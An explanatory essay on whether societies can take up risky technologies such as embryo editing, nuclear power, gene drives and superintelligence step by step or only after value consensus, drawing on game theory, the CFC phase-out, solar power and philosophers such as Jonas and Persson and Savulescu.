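# Can societies adopt risky technologies step by step, without first agreeing on values?

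## What is a no-alternatives situation?

A no-alternatives situation is one in which only one course is open in practice. Such situations matter to an old dispute over whether a society must come to share certain values before it adopts a powerful and risky technology, or can go ahead by small steps while its members still disagree. A family can also face one. Suppose both partners in a couple have sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease. Each carries two faulty copies of the same gene, and a child inherits one copy from each parent, so every child they conceive together will have the disease. Other couples at risk can use preimplantation genetic testing, in which a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and transfers one that is free of the disease. This couple would have no disease-free embryo to transfer. They could have a child through adoption or with a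 donor's egg or sperm, but if they want a healthy child genetically related to both of them, they would need someone to edit the gene in the embryo.

Such couples are very rare. If a share *q* of the copies of a gene in a population is faulty, and people pair off at random, a person has two faulty copies with probability *q*², and both partners in a couple do with probability *q*⁴. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a joint report of the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, puts *q* at about 0.0045 for a typical serious recessive disease. That gives roughly four couples in ten billion for any one gene. There are more such couples where a faulty gene is common. The report cites an estimate of about 80 couples among African Americans for sickle cell disease, compared with one or two in the whole United States for cystic fibrosis.

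### Three sources

"No-alternatives situation" is not an established term. Here it covers societies as well as couples. A society can get into such a situation in three ways: it has no substitute for the technology, its present system is entrenched, or its rivals will adopt the technology whatever the society does.

The couple has no alternative. No other medical option would do what they want, and no amount of money or political will could produce one by next year.

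Fossil fuels are the standard example of entrenchment. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that the technologies and institutions of industrial economies developed together around coal, oil and gas. He argued that increasing returns to scale (a technology gets cheaper and more convenient as more people use it) then kept out rivals, even carbon-saving ones with apparent economic advantages. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, add that the equipment is costly and lasts for decades. The World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* describes mechanisms that are partly social: a common belief that carbon-intensive habits are natural, the convenience of a shared standard, and the vested interests of those who benefit from the current system. Unlike in the couple's case, substitutes exist, but switching to them is difficult.

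Competition can create a different kind of no-alternatives situation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of powerful AI that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. On his account, a company in this position can refuse to build, but its refusal won't change the outcome. He still left room for an alternative in which democracies deny autocracies the chips they need, then use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

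People also use "there is no alternative" as a reason to permit a risk, and this use calls for caution. In medicine the reasoning is fairly rigorous. Doctors tend to try a new and uncertain treatment first on severely ill patients who have no other options, because those patients have the most to gain and the least to lose. The National Academies commission applied the same rule to embryo editing. It would limit first use to couples who cannot have an unaffected embryo, or whose chance per embryo is 25 percent or lower and who have already tried a cycle of embryo testing without success. Britain likewise allowed mitochondrial replacement, a technique that swaps in a donor's mitochondrial DNA, only where embryo testing was very unlikely to help. In both cases, requiring a lack of alternatives limits the permission to a few people.

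The argument from competition has no such limit. If rivals will build the technology anyway, the hundredth developer has as much reason to build it as the first. In politics, the phrase can also end a discussion. Margaret Thatcher told a Conservative conference in 1980 that people accepted there was "no real alternative" to her economic programme, and critics have complained ever since that the slogan makes a choice look like a necessity. Anyone who accepts the phrase too quickly shifts the burden of proof from the advocate, who no longer has to show that the risk is worth taking, to the doubter, who has to produce another option.

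### What would have to change first?

The question is whether a society in a no-alternatives situation can move towards a powerful and risky technology in limited steps while its members still disagree about ultimate values, or whether it needs universal cultural change first.

Much depends on what "universal cultural change" means. In the strictest reading, every person, or at least every organised group, has come to accept the technology. Each dissenting church, party or region then has a veto, so a large society is unlikely ever to meet the condition on anything contested. A looser reading requires only that most people's values shift so that they accept what they once found repugnant or reckless, which opinion surveys can at least try to measure. The phrase may instead refer to the values of the people who decide, such as legislators, regulators, company heads and senior engineers. Their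 values can shift within a few years while the public hardly notices, and an election or a change of management can shift them back.

Permission by a lawful procedure does not require agreement on values. A parliament can pass a bill by three votes, and a regulator can then issue a licence, without anyone on the losing side changing their beliefs. British couples who use mitochondrial replacement rely on this sort of permission. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers of an international summit on gene editing asked for "broad societal consensus" before any clinical use of heritable edits and, separately, for regulatory oversight. They did not define the consensus. The 2020 commission left it to each country to decide whether to allow such edits, and addressed only how a country that allowed them should proceed.

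These differences are easy to miss in an argument. Two people may argue about whether consensus has to come first when one means unanimity and the other means a parliamentary majority, even though they might agree on every actual case.

### Who bears the risk, and can the step be undone?

How much agreement it seems reasonable to demand depends heavily on the technology. The two properties that matter most are whether its effects can be undone and how far they spread. The 2015 National Academies summit statement compares edits to a patient's blood cells with edits to an embryo. The first are meant to affect only that patient, and the organisers were content to leave such treatments to the ordinary regulators of gene therapy. The second pass to that person's descendants. The statement warned that once such changes enter the population, they would be "difficult to remove" and would not stay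 within any one community or country.

One property is whether the risk stays with the adopters. Spillover risk is risk that falls on people who did not choose the technology. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Adams (1991), in *Cultural and Sociotechnical Values*, stressed that the public responds differently to risks it has chosen and feels it controls. He criticized technical experts who calculate the size of a risk without asking who will bear it.

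The other property is whether a society can undo the step, which takes more than stopping. A government can ban further use of a technology and still be left with the effects of earlier use.

The table sorts IVF, nuclear power, self-spreading gene drives, and superintelligence by the four possible combinations of the two properties. A self-spreading gene drive is a stretch of DNA that most offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

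| | The society can undo the step | The society cannot undo it, or only at very great cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk stays mainly with the adopters** | IVF | (none of the four) |
| **Risk spills over to others** | Nuclear power | Self-spreading gene drive; superintelligence |

The empty cell is not entirely an accident. From the patient's point of view, a permanent edit to their own cells would belong there. But a society whose members bear only the risks they chose can usually stop the practice and care for the people it has harmed. Adopters tend to lose control over the decision to stop when the risks spill over to other people.

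All four placements are debatable. IVF is in the safest cell because the prospective parents accept the treatment and a clinic can stop offering it. But the child's health is most at stake, and the National Academies commission noted that the child, unlike the parents, cannot consent to any assisted reproduction. Someone who counts the child as a third party would move IVF down a row.

Nuclear power fairly clearly belongs in the spillover row. Adams mentions persistent effects on the mental health of people living near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. The column is harder to decide, because a country can close its reactors, but their waste will outlast the government that closed them, and a bad accident can make land unusable for generations. Refusing nuclear power does not eliminate spillover, since coal also causes harm. Adams complained that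 the public worried far more about unlikely reactor disasters than about the known deaths from mining and burning coal.

The gene drive is in the bottom right because animals cross borders and nobody can recall them, though a design that dies out after some generations would belong further left.

Superintelligence is the most contested of the four. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt the technology's development. If that is right, superintelligence belongs in the far corner of the table, and no later step can repair the error. The essay *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues, with only moderate confidence, that even gradual change offers no safe way of "muddling through" without perfect safeguards. Amodei also considers the danger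 global, but he thinks there is a good chance that research on steering AI systems will succeed in time, which implies that developers will be able to correct their course for a while. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the table's column, whether errors can be corrected, since hardly anyone involved believes that the risk would stay with the adopters.

### Terms for change over time

Three more terms describe how one step bears on the next.

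*Path dependence* means that later outcomes depend on the order and accidents of earlier steps. George Stephenson used the track width of early coal tramways for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, others copied him, and more than half of the world's railways now use that width.

*Lock-in* is a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave, even if most people would prefer another. The usual examples are power stations and roads, but *Unlocking lock-in and path dependency* (Goldstein et al., 2022) extends the idea to a much wider range of social and environmental problems.

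*Incremental adoption* means taking up a technology in limited steps, judging each by the results of the last, without first agreeing on ultimate values. The technical part of the 2020 commission's plan for embryo editing is incremental in this sense. It would begin with about 10 to 20 couples, and researchers would study the outcomes before anyone decided on wider use.

### The two views

On the consensus-first view, a society should not adopt a powerful technology until its values or culture have changed, or until there is broad agreement. People who hold this view are thinking of the bottom row of the table, especially its right-hand end. They argue that people who will bear a risk they did not choose have a claim to be asked, and one country's parliament cannot ask people beyond its borders. If a society with poor values takes an irreversible step, it cannot try again with better ones.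 A powerful technology also lets its owners act on their existing motives at a larger scale, so greed or rivalry that once did limited harm may do unlimited harm. Supporters of this view therefore think a no-alternatives situation calls for more care than usual, because people who feel they must act are badly placed to judge whether they should. They can grant that agreement is slow and that people die because of delay, but they hold that some mistakes would do far more harm.

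On the incremental view, a society can adopt a risky technology without settling its deepest disagreements, provided that it takes limited steps and learns from each. Much of the reasoning comes from Adams, who doubted that values form a separate and higher domain with which technology "must somehow be brought into harmony". He observed that rival value positions coexist uneasily and rarely displace one another. If so, a society that waits for one of them to win may wait for ever. He also thought that people keep revising their standards in light of what they do and what happens to them, so some of the agreement that others want in advance could come only from experience. He warned that treating values as fixed and basic polarises the argument and perhaps paralyses it. The incremental view does not oblige anyone to accept every technology on offer. A step that turns out badly is a reason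 to stop, and people may agree that it was bad even if they would never agree on why.

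## Is it ever true that a society has no alternative?

Some writers think that societies are always in a no-alternatives situation, at least with important technologies. This view is a form of *technological determinism*, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If determinists are right, the consensus-first and incremental views both lose most of their point, because a society can't choose to wait or to go slowly.

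Scholars mostly use "determinist" as a criticism. Allan Dafoe, then a director at the AI company Google DeepMind, described the dispute over technological determinism in a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Jacques Ellul, Langdon Winner and others had written about technology almost as if it were an agent that carries people along. Later, social constructivists studied how particular machines came about. They found people with rival plans, many dead ends, and no reason in advance why the bicycle should look the way it does, so they dismissed the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own. Dafoe thinks they went too far, because close study of one workshop can't explain why chipmakers kept up the same rate of improvement for decades, or why it is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power.

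### The case for inevitability

Bostrom (2009) stated the idea precisely in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The route matters little, he argued, because even if funders neglect a technology, general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

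Bostrom's conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might be too hard for anyone ever to reach, or people might continue research forever without developing a technology they could have had. Bostrom also set no date for when a capability would be obtained, and he noted that people who obtain one need not use it. So the conjecture allows for a society that leaves a dangerous technology alone for centuries.

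Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, adds that a civilisation that has mostly lost interest in a technology can still end up with it, because one person or a small group may need or want it. But in *Differential Technology Development*, he argues that people have good reason to coordinate so that the conjecture turns out false, since some possible technologies might be able to end the world.

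Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes a much bolder claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find once it has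 developed far enough.

They acknowledge that governments have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, but say it was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. They think the fair test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the attempt collapsed within five years. They conclude that governments can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it. They apply this to AI that replaces human workers entirely, and say the only real choice is whether to hasten it.

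Dafoe describes how competition can push groups to adopt a technology even if nobody wants the outcome. Many groups can ignore a new technology until one of them adopts it and gains an advantage. The others then come under pressure to follow, and those that refuse tend to lose their resources to those that adopt it.

*Shared intentions and the advance of cumulative culture in hunter-gatherers* (2015) models a similar process mathematically. Members of a group meet in pairs, and each uses either an old technique or a new one. Two users of the old technique get 1 each, two users of the new one get α each, where α is more than 1, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. A lone innovator therefore gains nothing, and a group can keep the old technique even though everyone would be better off switching. Once 90 percent have switched, the whole group moves up a level. In each generation, a group may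 also face a randomly chosen invader, which replaces it if the invader's technology is more advanced. Groups can go without advancing for a while, but over time those that advanced replace them. The model assumes that the better-equipped group always wins, so it illustrates Dafoe's argument without giving it much independent support.

### The open door

Historians have long held that technology does not force a society's choices. The medievalist Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, used the image in *War and Technology* (2009), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He thinks technology shapes warfare more than any other outside force does, but he denies that it determines anything. In *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020), he went further and concluded that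 nothing in human behaviour is deterministic.

Dafoe can accept Roland's image of technology as a door. He replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." A king whose neighbours have cannon is free to do without them, but he may lose his kingdom. Roland's image refutes the idea that machines leave people no choice at all. It leaves out the consequences of refusing, which are what matter to most people who claim to have no alternative.

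Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute, replies point by point to an essay by Mechanize. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago starts with the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. He rejects the usual explanation that they had no suitable draught animals, because people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He adds that Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Peoples in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state.

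A determinist can answer that all these things arrived in the end. Drago replies that this makes the claim unfalsifiable. If a technology appears late, determinists can say that it wasn't decisive yet, and if it never appears, they can say that it wasn't important. He also points out that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim, from technologies in general emerging almost spontaneously once the conditions are right to only those that bring overwhelming advantages.

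He is right that the claim has been narrowed, but the narrow claim is the one that matters here, and his examples hardly weaken it. The Aztecs did without carts for centuries, until the Spanish conquered them and brought carts. Isolation had protected the Aztec way of doing things from competitors. This is roughly what Dafoe would predict, though disease and local allies contributed much to the conquest.

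Drago then argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy for decades before it could compete, and the Apollo programme put people on the moon long before ordinary demand would have. He hopes investors will do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, since such tools are already useful and many people would pay to keep their place in the economy. He admits that he can't guarantee this will work. He also has a stake in it, because he co-founded a company that builds this kind of AI. Mechanize has a stake in its own position too, and its essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job.

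The order in which technologies arrive matters more than Barnett and colleagues allow. They write as though delay were close to failure. Sandberg points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines or antibiotics to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. He defines *differential technology development* as reducing risk by speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. Even someone who believes the completion conjecture has a reason to do this.

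Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together, and so could choose which technologies to develop. Some apparent inevitability is also created by people who want the outcome. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* gives the example of Ohio State University, which made AI use compulsory for its students. The essay also quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who in the 1970s called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience." This is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that any particular competitive race is imaginary.

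### The race as a game

Game theory makes it easier to see when competition really removes a society's choice. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each adopt a risky technology or not. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B refrains, country A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refraining. In either case, A does better by adopting. So does B, so both adopt and get 2 each, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both refrained. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep its own.

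If the lone adopter's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A's best choice depends on B's. If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and only 2.5 by adopting, so A refrains too. If B adopts, A still does better to adopt. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries refrain and one in which both adopt. Neither country would gain by switching on its own from either outcome.

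A's choice now depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to B refraining. Refraining gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Adopting gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Refraining is better when *p* is more than two thirds. Each country therefore needs fairly strong assurance that the other will refrain, which might come from inspectors, satellites or a good record, but neither has to change its values or share the other's religion or politics.

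In the original game, no amount of assurance is enough, because with a payoff of 4 for the lone adopter, adopting beats refraining by exactly 1 whatever *p* is. The payoffs have to change. A trade penalty that cut the lone adopter's payoff by 1.5 would change them enough, as would a substitute that gave most of the benefit without the risk. A change of values could also work, if people came to hate winning by adopting alone, but it is only one of the options.

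The figures are invented, and real governments don't know their payoffs. People disagree, for example, about whether the winner of the race between AI companies gets a prize or a catastrophe. Two governments might be in the second game while both believe they are in the first. Each would then adopt the technology because of a mistake that better information could have corrected.

### A trap that its members want to leave

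In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured something like this among more than 1,000 American students. They asked about TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September 2023. The students first said how much money they would want to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Then they said how much they would want if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate for pay. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to receive, for all the participants to deactivate, themselves included.

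The students had a financial reason to answer truthfully. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would get it only if their earlier answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated their price could therefore lose a deal they wanted. The students also heard that the mass deactivation would go ahead if the researchers could recruit two thirds of their university.

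| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users with a negative value for the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

The average user would have paid to be rid of TikTok, provided that the others went too, although the top row alone suggests that the students valued it. Here *u*(1, *X*) is a user's well-being when a share *X* of other people use the platform, *u*(0, *X*) is a non-user's, and well-being is set at zero when nobody uses it. A person is trapped when *u*(1, *X*) is greater than *u*(0, *X*) but less than zero. For the average TikTok user, *u*(1, *X*) was −24 dollars, and using it was worth 55 dollars more than not using it, so *u*(0, *X*), the well-being of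 someone left out, was about −79 dollars.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that people who didn't use the platforms would pay even more than users to have them switched off. Users who wanted the platform gone most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. The economists ran the same experiment on map apps as a check and found no trap, so the result doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of technology or from the way they asked the questions.

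The second row of the table suggests that these students needed more than assurance. Even when others had been asked to leave, about 70 percent of users still put a positive value on staying, so many of them would probably have returned. Their situation is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to the game with two stable outcomes, and Bursztyn and colleagues make the same comparison. The students would need a rule that binds everyone, but they wouldn't need new values, because many of them already wished that the platform didn't exist.

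The experiment has limits. College students are heavy users, and giving up an app for four weeks is much easier than giving up a weapon or a source of energy. Participants thought the mass Instagram deactivation had only about a 45 percent chance of happening, and some students would have stayed on the platform even if it had. The researchers think these last two facts, if anything, make their estimates of the harm too low.

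### When governments have held back

We can test whether competition leaves societies no alternative by looking for governments that gave up a useful technology. The record is mixed, and for each case we need to ask whether people really held back and what they lost by doing so.

Biological weapons are a partial success for restraint. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and the 1972 convention banned their development, production and stockpiling but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people. In the game, the Soviets took the lone adopter's payoff. Yet when their programme came to light, the United States did not restart its own. American restraint was real, but the United States gave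 up little, because its planners thought that germs were unreliable weapons and that nuclear weapons deterred attack anyway. Sandberg thinks the taboo still reduces the spread of these weapons, though he notes the lack of enforcement and expects the risk to grow.

Restraint has held up better for human reproductive cloning. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, most countries condemned or banned the cloning of people, and there is still no credible evidence of a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues call this a "genuine counterexample" but discount it because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. Sandberg gives a simpler explanation, that very few people want it. Either way, societies have given up almost nothing by holding back, except perhaps some research. Since 1996, the United States has barred federal money for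 research that destroys embryos, and Sandberg describes how private funders and individual states partly filled the gap.

Concorde carried passengers from London to New York in about three and a half hours from 1977 until 2003, when supersonic airliners went out of service. Congress had cancelled money for an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. These political decisions closed most of the routes on which such an aircraft might have been profitable. But Concorde also burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, and only two airlines bought it. Without it, travellers could still cross the ocean on ordinary jets, though the trip took several hours longer. This restraint may not last, since President Trump ordered the repeal of the overland ban in June 2025.

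None of these cases meets Mechanize's test, which requires a technology with an overwhelming advantage and no substitute. The ban on blinding laser weapons comes a little closer. Governments agreed to it in 1995, when production seemed imminent but no army had yet used the weapons in battle. The Red Cross described it as the first such ban on a weapon of military interest since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. States have mostly respected it, although some have developed lasers that dazzle people without permanently blinding them.

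Comparing such cases, Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a say. He adds that none of the bans held completely. This pattern fits the game reasonably well, because visible equipment gives the other side assurance and weak demand lowers the lone adopter's payoff. But a technology could combine all the features that make bans fail, and the claim that nobody can refuse it might then be close to true for as long as those features last.

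### How governments and firms replaced CFCs

Situations in which a society has no alternative don't always last. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that an American team led by Thomas Midgley developed in 1928 for refrigerators. Earlier refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, could poison people, while CFCs were stable, non-toxic and didn't burn. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, foams and the cleaning of electronics.

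In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Some Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or a hand pump, often more cheaply. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1980, when it seemed that regulators would not press further and the substitutes would cost more. A refrigerator maker at that time could fairly have said it had no alternative.

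In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised little more than to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, and they did not commit to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont said it would support international limits, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

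In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a freeze on the main CFCs and then a cut of half by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and no one was selling a replacement for CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioners on any scale. Britain and France, which had producers to protect, had resisted deep cuts, and newspapers reported that the US interior secretary preferred to recommend hats and sunglasses. The governments agreed on a target and a timetable before substitutes were widely available, even though they differed on much else.

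The protocol also changed the payoffs. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a lone producer would lose much of its market. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their switch away from CFCs.

Firms now had a reason to finish the research. In March 1988, days after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Chemical companies began selling new refrigerants, and electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid cleaning them. As each replacement proved workable, governments tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

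Governments adopted this ban step by step and could correct the mistakes of one step in the next. People did first have to agree that the ozone layer was worth protecting, which is more prior agreement than a strict incrementalist might like, but hardly anyone who believed the science disputed it. They didn't have to give up refrigeration or car air conditioning, and most of them never noticed the change.

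### Solar power and protected niches

Solar panels took longer and had no single treaty behind them. In the mid-1970s a solar module cost roughly $100 per watt in 2019 dollars. By 2019 it cost less than 40 cents, and prices have fallen further since. The price follows a learning curve, dropping by about a fifth each time the total number of panels ever made doubles. At that rate a hundredfold fall takes about 21 doublings, so the total must grow roughly two million times, and somebody has to buy the early panels while they are still expensive.

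Satellite makers were the first to buy solar cells on any scale, because in orbit the alternative was a battery that soon ran flat. Buyers with equipment far from the grid, such as offshore platforms and telephone relays, followed. Japan began to subsidise rooftop systems in the 1990s. In 2000 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens guaranteed solar producers a high price for 20 years, though the Christian Democrats opposed the law. The guarantee drew in investors, Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to meet the demand, and the price of panels fell for everyone, including people who had never cared about the climate.

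Dutch researchers built a theory around such cases. René Kemp, Johan Schot and Remco Hoogma argued in 1998 that radical technologies usually start out worse than what they are meant to replace, so they need a *protected niche*, a limited setting where users or governments accept their faults for a time. In a niche, engineers and users learn what works, expectations become more definite, and firms and officials with an interest in success start to form a network. Protection that lasts too long can keep a bad technology in use, so they wanted sponsors to withdraw the protection gradually. In 2002, Frank Geels placed niches beneath two broader levels. The *regime* is the established combination of technology, rules, skills and habits, and above it is the *landscape* of slow outside pressures such as wars, oil prices and public concern about the environment. A niche technology tends to break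 through when landscape pressure weakens the regime. Geels studied the steamship, which was used on rivers and to carry subsidised mail before it replaced sail on the oceans.

The theory describes past successes better than it predicts future ones. Many protected technologies failed, and a historian who starts from a successful one will always find a niche in its past. Drago also overstates renewables' share of electricity production by putting it at close to half. Worldwide, the share was closer to a third in 2024, much of it from old hydroelectric dams, and fossil fuels still supplied more than half.

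Still, the alternative to coal that Barnett and colleagues take for granted exists partly because people paid for it when it was a poor bargain, some of them out of conviction. The German Greens grew out of the movement against nuclear power, and without voters who shared their values the guaranteed price might never have passed. But only a minority large enough to join a coalition had to change its values, and the change had to last only until the panels were cheap. Phasing out CFCs took less of a change in outlook but more formal agreement between states, because one country that kept producing them could damage the ozone layer for all the others. By contrast, one country could start supporting solar panels on its own, and its neighbours could buy the cheaper panels that resulted.

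## Why might moral or cultural change have to come first?

Governments and firms could afford mistakes when they phased out CFCs and built up solar power. People who hold the consensus-first view worry about technologies that would give nobody a second attempt. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technology increases people's power to destroy faster than people improve their judgement about how to use it.
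2. Some of the errors that this power makes possible are beyond repair.
3. Trial and error works only when people survive their errors and can repair them.
4. People should therefore improve their judgement before they use such a power, because they can't count on improving it afterwards.

An incrementalist can accept the argument's first three steps for some technologies, and the argument doesn't apply to technologies whose errors people can repair. The conclusion also assumes that people can improve their judgement about a technology before they have it, and that nobody else will use it in the meantime.

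### Cultural lag and the imperative of responsibility

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the best-known version of the first step in *Social Change* (1922). He separated material culture, such as tools and factories, from the laws, customs and beliefs that people use to manage it. Material culture usually changes first, and he called the delay before the rest catches up *cultural lag*. His main example was industrial accidents. From about 1870, fast machinery injured large numbers of American workers, but courts kept requiring injured workers to prove that the employer was at fault, a rule that suited small workshops. States only began to pass effective workers' compensation laws around 1910.

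Ogburn did not conclude that the factories should have waited. Legislators did catch up, but too late for the people who had already lost hands. His example also fits poorly with the view that consensus must come first, because a legislator in 1860 would hardly have known what law to write.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology creates a new moral duty. Earlier moral philosophers, he said, could concentrate on how people treat their neighbours and contemporaries, because human actions rarely affected anyone else. Technology now affects the whole planet and the distant future, and people's ability to predict its effects has not kept up. Jonas thought people therefore have a duty to act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life.

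Evolution can continue despite countless mistakes, he argued, because it works by small steps, none of which puts everything at risk. Modern technology loses that protection by compressing many small steps into a few enormous ones, so he distrusted trial and error. He concluded that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of great benefit, even if the disaster is less likely.

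Taken literally, this rule can forbid too much, since someone can usually imagine a disaster from *not* adopting a technology. A society without a powerful new medicine might die of a plague. Jonas partly avoids the problem by reserving the rule for gambles with humanity as a whole, but the rule doesn't help when both choices are gambles of that kind.

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy more than to private conduct, so he did not need every citizen to adopt it. But he doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he had in mind, and he considered whether a well-informed, well-meaning tyranny might do better. Many readers found this the most alarming part of the book.

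### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about relatives and neighbours, neglect the distant future, and feel little more for a thousand victims than for ten. They also feel far less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. These dispositions did limited damage when people could affect only those nearby.

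The argument relies on the claim, made by Persson and Savulescu (2011) in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, that it is easier to harm than to benefit. A life goes well only while many conditions hold at once, and removing any one of them can end it. Most drivers could kill a dozen pedestrians in a minute, but hardly any will ever have the chance to save a dozen lives. Vaccines have saved many millions of people, but that took thousands of researchers, officials and nurses, and a small group with an engineered virus might need far less help to do comparable damage. The claim is about what a few people can do on their own, so it is compatible with technology having done far more good than harm so far.

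A simple calculation shows why Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to reach more than a few people. Suppose *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so over some period. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If a million people have the means and *p* is one in a million, this probability is about 63 percent. If moral enhancement reduced *p* to zero for half of them and left the others unchanged, it would still be about 39 percent. The people who most need enhancement are also the least likely to volunteer, and in 2008 Persson and Savulescu suggested that safe moral enhancements, if anyone ever developed them, should be compulsory.

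But the risk depends as much on how many people have the technology (*N*) as on how dangerous each of them is (*p*). Making everyone ten times less dangerous reduces the risk to about 10 percent, and so does letting only a tenth as many people have the technology. Licences and locked laboratories can therefore substitute for some moral improvement. The case for changing everyone's character is strong only where governments can't restrict access, a possibility Bostrom later developed in his vulnerable world hypothesis. Persson and Savulescu see the connection between moral improvement and external control, since they also accept much more surveillance.

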